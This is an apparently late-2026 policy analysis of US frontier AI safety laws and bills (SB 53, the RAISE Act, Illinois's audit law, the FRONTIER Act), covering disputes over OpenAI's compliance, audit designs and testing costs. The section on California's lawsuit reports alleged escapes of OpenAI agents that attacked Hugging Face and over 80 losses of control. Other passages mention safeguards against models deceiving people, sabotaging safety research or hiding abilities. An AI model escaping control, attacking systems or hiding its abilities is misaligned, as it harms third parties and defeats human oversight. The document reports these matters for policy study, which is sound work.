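Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog non-profit the Midas Project, has described the result as a very low floor. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quotes him as saying that a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it. This is still a real change from the voluntary years, because a company that breaks its framework can now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the Attorney General can seek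 it.

### What New York adds

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's own plan allowed the release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's.

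| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds |
| Testing | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Supervision | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, can make rules and charges developers fees |
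| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General |

The shorter deadline will matter most in the first days after an incident, when a developer may not yet know what its model did. New York's new office could matter more in the long run because it can write regulations, and so might eventually require more detail than the statute does. It also charges developers fees that help pay for their supervision. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting in place of the state's, but SB 53 does not let it specify what a good framework contains.

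The RAISE Act's main duties have not taken effect, so nobody has enforced them yet. California's SB 53 has been in force for almost a year.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

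Nolan reports that OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards on models labeled high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards and so broke its own framework.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and internal experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

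Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project, a watchdog, added that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This weakens OpenAI's case, although leading a benchmark does not prove that a model has the degree of autonomy the framework refers to. The Midas Project's stronger argument is that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI could have clarified it before the release. SB 53 would have allowed this if OpenAI published a justification.

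OpenAI wrote the rule, chose the proxy tests and decided that the condition for extra safeguards did not apply. Only a court could overrule the company, and only if the Attorney General sued. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on GPT-5.3-Codex had followed by early December 2026.

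### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet regulatory obligations. Its four risk categories match those in the EU code. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for every category.

The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Instead, it had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability. The watchdog said that framework contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its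 approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

This allegation looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because it depends much less on how one reads an ambiguous phrase. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears to have broken its framework. If it assigned them privately, it would still have to explain why its system cards did not summarise the results, since SB 53 requires a summary of assessments made under the framework. OpenAI could argue that its older evaluations were equivalent, but that would be hard to show for loss of control if the older framework does not assess it.

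The case also suggests how European rules could affect enforcement in California. If a company writes a detailed framework for the EU's AI Office and uses the same document for SB 53, California's Attorney General can enforce the specific promises in it, even though SB 53 alone would have let the company promise much less.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face changed OpenAI's public position on SB 53 before it led to any court case. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of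 a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape from, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

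The suit has two claims, one under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance. Neither rests on SB 53's own penalty section, but a breach of SB 53 might still count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of failing to follow its internal policies, both of which can also violate SB 53.

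The available remedies may help explain why Bonta sued under older laws. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The older laws also let him challenge how OpenAI ran its tests without first identifying a broken promise in the company's framework.

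OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported.

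By early December 2026, no fine or lawsuit under SB 53's own penalty section had become public. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot see what OpenAI or anyone else has reported, and it is hard to tell how well the law is working. The Office of Emergency Services must begin producing anonymised annual summaries on 1 January 2027, which may at least show how many incidents it has reviewed.

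## Which American laws and bills require outside audits?

An early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing it. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to enact an audit requirement, and a bill in Congress would go further. An audit could help settle arguments like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outsider would have to check OpenAI's records against its framework.

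### Why an audit costs more than publication

A developer that has to hire an auditor pays a fee, but the fee may be the smaller part of the burden. The developer also has to give the auditor access to its records, systems and staff, which takes employees' time and extra security work. The auditor then writes a finding that the developer does not control.

That finding can make existing penalties more effective, because a breach is more likely to be discovered. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the company's expected loss is $50,000. An annual audit that raises the chance to 60% would raise the expected loss to $600,000.

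How much an audit improves testing depends on what the auditor has to judge. In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises. The auditor should catch a company that cut short a promised trial, but might find nothing wrong at one that promised only "appropriate methods" and then ran a weak test. In an *adequacy assessment*, the auditor judges whether the company's measures are good enough for the risk, so could fault both companies.

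### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

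The audit duty applies to frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays it. According to Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), the developer must publish a redacted version of the report and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It must also keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

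Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois based much of its law on SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires an audit. Illinois has developers write their own safety frameworks, so its auditors will probably spend much of their time checking whether a company follows the framework it wrote.

Even so, the Illinois audits could help other states enforce their laws. A developer will probably use one framework for California, New York and Illinois. If a published audit shows that the company broke that framework, California's Attorney General could use the finding in a case under SB 53.

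### Voluntary audits in California and at the White House

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. Neither restored the mandatory audits that legislators had removed from SB 53.

SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI models and systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says these organisations must have appropriate expertise and use credible methods. The scheme starts on 1 January 2027 under the state's Government Operations Agency. CIO Dive describes the assessments as checks of compliance with state law. A developer that wants an assessment would presumably pay for it and receive the result.

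AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* says the state agency may investigate a registered auditor, remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General. Registered auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle. Money the agency collects under the law goes into a fund for running the scheme.

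The two laws regulate auditors but don't require developers to hire one. A company that expects a bad result can skip the audit, unless a customer asks for a report or the company wants evidence of care for a future lawsuit. The laws may still help Illinois, whose developers will need competent auditors in 2028, because California will have spent a year setting standards for auditors by then.

The White House has also relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI, the Associated Press reported. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord has no legal force, so a company that objects to the auditor's price or conclusions can withdraw without being fined.

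### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The most detailed federal proposal began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, released in June, would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor licensed by a centre within the Commerce Department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry objected to the audits and the data companies would have to share.

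In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It requires licensed auditors only for the largest developers, but adds a simpler annual audit for a wider group. Both requirements apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | Annual audit | Licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending in three years |
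| Who audits | A third party with relevant expertise; neither side may have a financial interest in the other | An organisation with a Commerce Department licence |
| Who pays | The developer, which may not tie the fee to the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules that the department would write |
| Main question | Did the developer substantially follow its framework? | Do its framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
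| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who sees the full report | The developer and the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department at the same time as the developer; the US Attorney General on request |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted copy | A summary and a redacted copy |

The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover companies that are largely exempt from SB 53. A start-up that spent $2 billion on AI in three years and earned $100 million would be too small for California's penalties, but would need an annual audit under the FRONTIER Act.

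The annual audit would mainly check compliance, but a developer would find it harder to pass with a vague framework than the Illinois audit, because the Commerce Department would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Auditors could see unredacted documents and question staff. The developer could make them work on its premises and limit their notes, which would protect its secrets but might slow the audit.

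The licensed assessment looks at adequacy and covers models that a company uses only internally. After receiving the auditor's report, the developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems. The auditor then has seven days to say whether those plans are good enough. If the auditor later concludes that new information undermines a favourable report, it must tell the department and the developer within a week.

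The bill's standard for "acceptable" risk is loose. Safeguards need only be adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $1 billion and a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected harm is $200 million, so the model seems to pass. Spending another $5 million on testing and safeguards might halve that chance and cut the expected harm by $100 million, but the definition, read literally, would not require it. The Commerce Department could require more of auditors through regulation, but it would have to work within the definition.

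### What happens after a bad report

A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire a licensed auditor, denying it access or misrepresenting facts in its response. The bill doesn't expressly fine a developer for rejecting the auditor's recommendations. The Commerce Department would write the rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so the strength of the assessment would depend heavily on them.

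An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. For a company with billions in revenue, a suspension could cost far more than the audit. A company that disobeyed the order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. They would therefore have less at stake than the boiler insurers, who paid for the damage when their inspectors missed a crack. But an auditor could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That gives auditors a reason to report problems.

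The licensed assessments might also take a long time to begin. The duty would start at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first auditor able to take on a client. If no suitable organisation applied for a licence, it would never start.

OpenAI supports the independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. Its support is some evidence that it does not expect audits to be ruinous. Mandatory audits would also put the same burden on its largest competitors.

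### The Senate's alternatives

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary send auditors to test developers' products directly, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The Secretary could also demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, though the negotiators had not publicly defined "reasonable". Taxpayers would pay for the audits unless the government charged a fee, but developers would still pay for the staff time and computing needed to assist the auditors.

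Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which would establish a mandatory secure testing environment for the most advanced models before release (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Incident reporting would remain voluntary. Mandatory testing would address a weakness that a compliance audit does not, because a company can pass such an audit by faithfully following a framework that promises poor tests.

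### Should federal law replace state law?

The main political dispute is about *preemption*, the power of federal law to override state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors intended the clause to override existing state laws too, though the word "new" might leave room to argue that those laws survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at.

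Trahan argued that the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard", according to Capitol Releases. Without preemption, a developer could have to pay for both a federal audit and an Illinois audit of the same framework. The second audit would take additional staff time and might find little that the first had missed. Companies also have to meet different states' deadlines for reporting incidents.

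So far, though, the duplication looks modest. Davis Wright Tremaine says the three state laws are substantially harmonised and together amount to a national standard in practice. A company can meet most of their requirements by using one framework and working to the shortest deadline. The case for preemption would be stronger if many more states passed audit laws with conflicting standards.

Federal law could also be tougher than the state laws it replaced. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

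Opponents fear that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Encode AI and others in calling for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They wanted federal law to set minimum requirements and let states require more. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Illinois could not keep its own audit as a backup if the federal scheme started late, and New York's new AI office could not add stricter reporting rules.

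Opponents have another reason to worry, because the bill would let the Commerce Department raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to those models, and states could not impose their own audits in the meantime. The June draft limited preemption to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has no such limit.

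States would keep some power over developers in either case. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so it would probably allow lawsuits like California's case against OpenAI. If federal law had overridden SB 53, however, California would find it harder to base such a case on a breach of SB 53.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Trahan began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Illinois's audit requirement could survive if it were stricter. The rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties covering *recursive self-improvement*, where a developer's AI does most of the work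 of creating its successors.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The original bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later step. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless both houses pass it first.

There is some support in both parties for another attempt. Democratic senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation, while Cruz hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Trump may be the larger obstacle. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested to Reuters that he would not sign new AI rules. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at no fewer than 259 seats in the House and 56 in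 the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if all members voted, so an audit law would need many Republican votes unless the president changed his mind.

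## What do testing and safeguards cost?

An auditor's fee is a small part of what a developer spends on testing and safeguarding a frontier model. Think tanks, officials and industry figures have estimated that complying with testing and reporting rules costs between tens of thousands of dollars and about €1.4 million, per model or per year, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. But these estimates mostly cover staff time, reports and evaluations. Screening users' traffic for dangerous requests can cost many times more.

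### How the costs arise

Some of a developer's costs don't depend on how many models it releases. It has to write a safety framework, set up a way to report incidents, secure its servers and, in Illinois from 2028, hire an auditor every year. Each new model adds the cost of evaluations, outside experts and a model report.

The cost of safeguards that run on users' traffic grows with sales. If a classifier reads every request and answer, the developer pays for extra computing on each one. The classifier takes roughly the same share of computing costs whatever the company's size, whereas a testing budget becomes a smaller burden as sales grow.

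Some of the cost is lost revenue. A developer that holds a model back for a month loses that month's sales, and one whose classifier wrongly blocks a biology student may lose a customer.

### What the published estimates cover

The EU's code of practice gives no cost figure. It says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* notes.

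The most detailed estimate is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the think tank wrote to argue for stricter rules than negotiators were then considering. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) gives a rougher figure for a set of pre-release tests. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which is sceptical of the RAISE Act, estimates the hours needed to comply with it. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) collects estimates for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden.

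| Who made the estimate | Duty | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Article 28b of the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act | Salaries, expert interviews and costs in other regulated industries | About €0.8–1.4 million per model |
| Wilson | A set of pre-release evaluations | Rough calculation | About $235,000 per set |
| Rinehart | The RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025 | Asked several language models | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |
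| US Commerce Department | Proposed quarterly reports on advanced models | Official estimate of paperwork | 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies |
| Peko Wan, a technology executive | The same reports | Her own claim | $570,000–815,500 a year per company |

None of these estimates covers the final form of a law now in force. The Future Society came closest to pricing a test programme. It assumed that each model would need five staff for at least three months, on San Francisco salaries, on top of the company's existing red-teaming. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, this internal evaluation came to €362,500. It added €101,162 for external evaluation and €360,000 for documents and quality management. For a model a hundred times larger, it put internal evaluation at €644,042 and external evaluation at €410,201, and left the cost of documents unchanged.

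The think tank called its assumptions conservative, and some were, such as allowing for a second external evaluation in case the model failed the first. But for its external evaluation figure, it assumed a mature market with routine procedures, like those for auditing products. In 2023 academics and non-profits did most of this work, and frontier testing is still far from routine. The figure for documents came from the Commission's study of a different product with different rules, *high-risk systems*, which is the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses.

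The report also concluded that compliance would cost only 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model. That percentage depends heavily on how investment is measured. The report counted the full price of the chips, although a company can use the same chips for several models. It put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, while Wilson puts that model's training cost at $78 million. Compliance would cost over 1% of Wilson's figure, which is still small but well above the think tank's 0.22%.

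Rinehart's figures are weaker evidence because they come from asking language models to read the bill and guess how many hours of work it would require. He takes the wide spread of their answers as a sign that the costs are uncertain. Even the highest answer, 2,810 hours, implies a modest cost of about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian study he cites.

Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. The Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours works out to 333 per company if 15 companies report, but 1,000 if only five do. Industry groups called the total far too low. Wan put the cost much higher, but she runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her figure is weak evidence of a frontier developer's costs. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which government auditors found one paperwork estimate up to $270 million too low and another more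 than 12 million hours too high.

Rinehart also calculates costs in the billions for California rules on privacy and automated decisions. Those rules could cover as many as 52,326 businesses, so the totals are a poor guide to the cost of testing by a few frontier developers.

The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) analysis of SB 53 for legislators estimates what the law would cost the state but gives no figure for developers' costs.

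### What the tests themselves might cost

Computing for evaluations is cheap unless the developer repeats long tests many times. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, one of the UK institute's 100-million-token attempts on its simulated corporate network costs $1,000, and ten cost $10,000. A tester who worries about stopping the model too early could allow ten times as many tokens and still spend only $100,000 on ten attempts. Running dozens of such tests, each repeated enough to get a reliable result, costs millions.

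Human trials cost more because people do the work. An eight-week trial with 153 novices, like the one by Hong and colleagues, would cost about $2.3 million if pay, materials, laboratory space and supervision came to $15,000 a person. Wilson includes human uplift studies among the tests she has in mind, but spending her entire $235,000 on a trial of that size would provide only about $1,500 per participant.

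Halving the trial's margin of error would take roughly four times as many participants, or about 612, and on the same assumption would cost $9.2 million. The novices would also need eight weeks in the laboratory, during which a competitor might release a model. The EU's code lets developers choose other methods, so a company has strong financial reasons to prefer a question set that it can run overnight.

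The price of outside evaluators is harder to estimate because the market barely exists. Most are small non-profits, and nobody has settled who should fund them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Evaluators paid by developers may come to depend on them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare this with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at Enron while auditing the company and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

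A shortage of auditors could push up the price of audits. According to LawAI, Frazier, a critic of the RAISE bill, worries that there might be too few independent auditors to check compliance. New York dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois's audits and the EU's code will still create demand.

### A low and a high budget for one release

Anthropic's IPO filing gives an idea of the scale of a frontier developer. The company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

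The budget below is for a hypothetical model that accounts for a quarter of both figures during six months on sale, or about $4.1 billion in revenue and $2.2 billion in computing. All the amounts are illustrative assumptions, not Anthropic's actual spending. Employees cost $500,000 a year, outside experts cost $1,500 a day, and computing for tests costs $10 per million tokens.

| Item | Low case | High case |
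|---|---|---|
| Staff and documents | $1 million (8 people for three months) | $15 million (60 people for six months) |
| Computing for evaluations | $0.2 million (200 runs of 100 million tokens) | $10 million (1,000 runs of 1 billion tokens) |
| Experts and human trials | $0.3 million (20 experts for 10 days, no trial) | $3.8 million (50 experts for 20 days and a 153-person trial) |
| External evaluators and auditor | $0.5 million (one evaluator) | $8 million (four evaluators at $1.5 million each and a $2 million audit) |
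| Extra security | $1 million | $25 million |
| **Testing and security** | **$3 million** | **$62 million** |
| Classifiers on users' traffic | $22 million (1% more computing) | $550 million (25% more computing) |
| Refused legitimate requests | $1 million (0.05% of sales) | $18 million (1% of sales) |
| Delay | None | $56 million (four weeks) |
| **Total** | **$26 million** | **$686 million** |

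The last two losses count only the 45% of revenue that Anthropic had left after paying for computing. The figure for delay also assumes that the new model would have raised the whole company's sales by 5%.

The low case would probably satisfy SB 53. The high case is closer to the thorough testing that the EU's code describes, with separate outside evaluators for each of the four compulsory risks.

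Even in the high case, testing and security cost only 1.5% of the model's revenue. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts Anthropic's workforce at 5,300, so the 60 staff would be about 1% of it. Anthropic has also grown since the first half of the year, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to the same commentary. A company of this size could afford almost any test described so far.

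Classifiers make up most of both totals. In the high case, they cost nearly nine times as much as all the testing and security work, and the whole budget is 17% of the model's revenue. If that budget were all new spending, it would roughly double Anthropic's half-year operating loss of $693 million.

A developer can reduce that cost by running a cheap check on all traffic and sending only the most suspicious tenth to the expensive classifier. If the cheap check cost almost nothing, the $550 million would fall to about $55 million. The saving is only worthwhile if the cheap check rarely misses a dangerous request, so the developer would have to pay testers to attack that check as well.

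Delay is the most uncertain cost. Testing may overlap with other work before release and so add no delay. But if a competitor launches first, some customers may never come back, and the loss would continue well beyond the four weeks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's filing disclosed a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns, so developers do sometimes accept delays.

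### How much of this does the law add?

A developer would spend much of this budget anyway, if only to protect an expensive model and reassure its customers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* reviewed documents from more than a dozen companies and found passages relevant to measures in the draft code, but it did not assess whether the companies' practices would meet those measures.

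SB 53 probably adds little cost for a company that already publishes system cards. The bill's supporters call its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary of the debate. The company would pay mostly for lawyers' time, incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. The EU's code adds more cost, especially for outside evaluators, longer tests and detailed reports to the AI Office.

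The cost of a duty also depends on how much the company would later choose to spend without it. If a developer already spends $62 million on testing and security, a rule requiring it to spend that much costs it almost nothing this year. If the developer later wants to cut spending to $3 million to keep up with a careless rival, the same rule costs it $59 million. SB 53 would allow most of that cut, because the company could rewrite its framework first.

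### Do the duties entrench large firms?

Opponents of the RAISE Act argued that it would harm innovation. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* warned that the bill could divert resources from research to compliance. The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open-source AI, said the bill would limit access to American models and discourage research collaborations.

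The economic argument behind this objection is sound, because a large company can spread a fixed cost over more sales. In The Future Society's estimates, compliance costs rise by about 70% between the smallest model and the largest, while investment grows 33-fold, so their share of investment falls from 1.34% to 0.07%. A $3 million testing budget would be 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but 30% for one with $10 million.

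American legislators have mostly answered the objection by exempting small companies. To address opponents' concerns about SB 53, California legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). New York later adopted the same figure, so both laws largely exclude the start-ups and universities that critics worried about.

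The objection has more force in Europe, where computing power alone determines whether a model is presumed to need testing, so a company with hardly any revenue can face the full set of duties. Reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ operations still takes a large investment, which The Future Society in 2023 estimated at €234 million. Wilson argues that such training costs keep competitors out more than safety tests do. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to cross the threshold, and testing will take up a larger share of their budgets.

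Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. They argue that thresholds based on training can soon go out of date, partly because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A rule based on company size would also be easier on newcomers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) finds similar advantages in requiring safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, from only a few well-resourced developers. These developers can absorb the cost, and the regulator can review each case more promptly and thoroughly.

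Small companies can build dangerous models too, and exempting them leaves the public unprotected from those models. The burden is also heavier for companies just above the threshold than for the largest ones. For a developer with $500 million in sales, the high-case budget for testing and security would take about 12% of revenue for a single release. The objection that regulation keeps new companies out is therefore weak against SB 53's paperwork, but it would be considerably stronger against a law that required every large developer to test thoroughly.

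Vanschoren suggests cheaper ways to include smaller developers. Every general-purpose model would get an inexpensive first screening, and only those that were capable enough, showed warning signs or were meant for sensitive uses would need the costly safety tests. Developers could also share testing infrastructure and open-source benchmarks. Sharing would work better for question sets and hacking exercises than for human trials, which need new participants each time.

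### What taxpayers pay for

When a government institute tests a model at public expense, the developer gets a subsidy. If an outside evaluation costs $1.5 million, as in the high-case budget, a free one is worth that much to the company. That amount hardly matters to Anthropic or OpenAI, but it could help a smaller developer considerably.

Public funding lets an institute report bad results without fear of losing a client, which is a better reason for it than saving developers money. But it makes taxpayers bear a cost that a profitable industry creates and could easily afford.

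Governments can avoid this by charging the industry as a whole. New York will fund its new AI office this way, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A similar fee could pay for independent tests, with the regulator choosing the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie recommend learning from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The boiler owners paid for inspection collectively.

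California has left more of the cost to taxpayers. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million on SB 53 in the first financial year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. The department said it could not do the work without extra funding. The law also provides for planning CalCompute, a large public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. State officials estimated that planning alone would cost $2.5 million. If the state builds the cluster, some small developers could use it to run safety tests they could not otherwise afford.

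## Are the penalties large enough to outweigh the incentive to race?

A developer that cut its testing and security budget for one release from $62 million to $3 million would save $59 million. California's maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so one fine would not deter that developer even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can fine a company far more, and governments can also take a model off the market. Whether these penalties are enough depends on how likely they are and how much the company gains by releasing first.

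### When does skipping a test pay?

For a developer that cares only about money, skipping a test pays when

*S* > *p* × *F* + *L*

*S* is the saving, meaning the cost of the test plus any profit from an earlier release. *F* is the fine, and *p* is the chance of having to pay it. *L* is the company's other potential losses, such as lost customers or restricted sales, weighted by how likely they are.

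The chance of a fine is usually much lower than the chance of discovery. Suppose the regulator has a 30% chance of learning about a skipped test, a 40% chance of then bringing a case, and a 50% chance of winning if it does. The chance of a fine is 6%, so a $100 million fine deters the company about as much as a certain loss of $6 million. The fine may also be well below the legal maximum. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted when it sets a fine.

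It is hard to estimate how much a company saves by skipping a test, because nobody knows in advance what the test would find. If the result is reassuring, the company pays only for the test, but an alarming result can lead to months of delay. A company that suspects its model is dangerous therefore has the most to gain from skipping the test.

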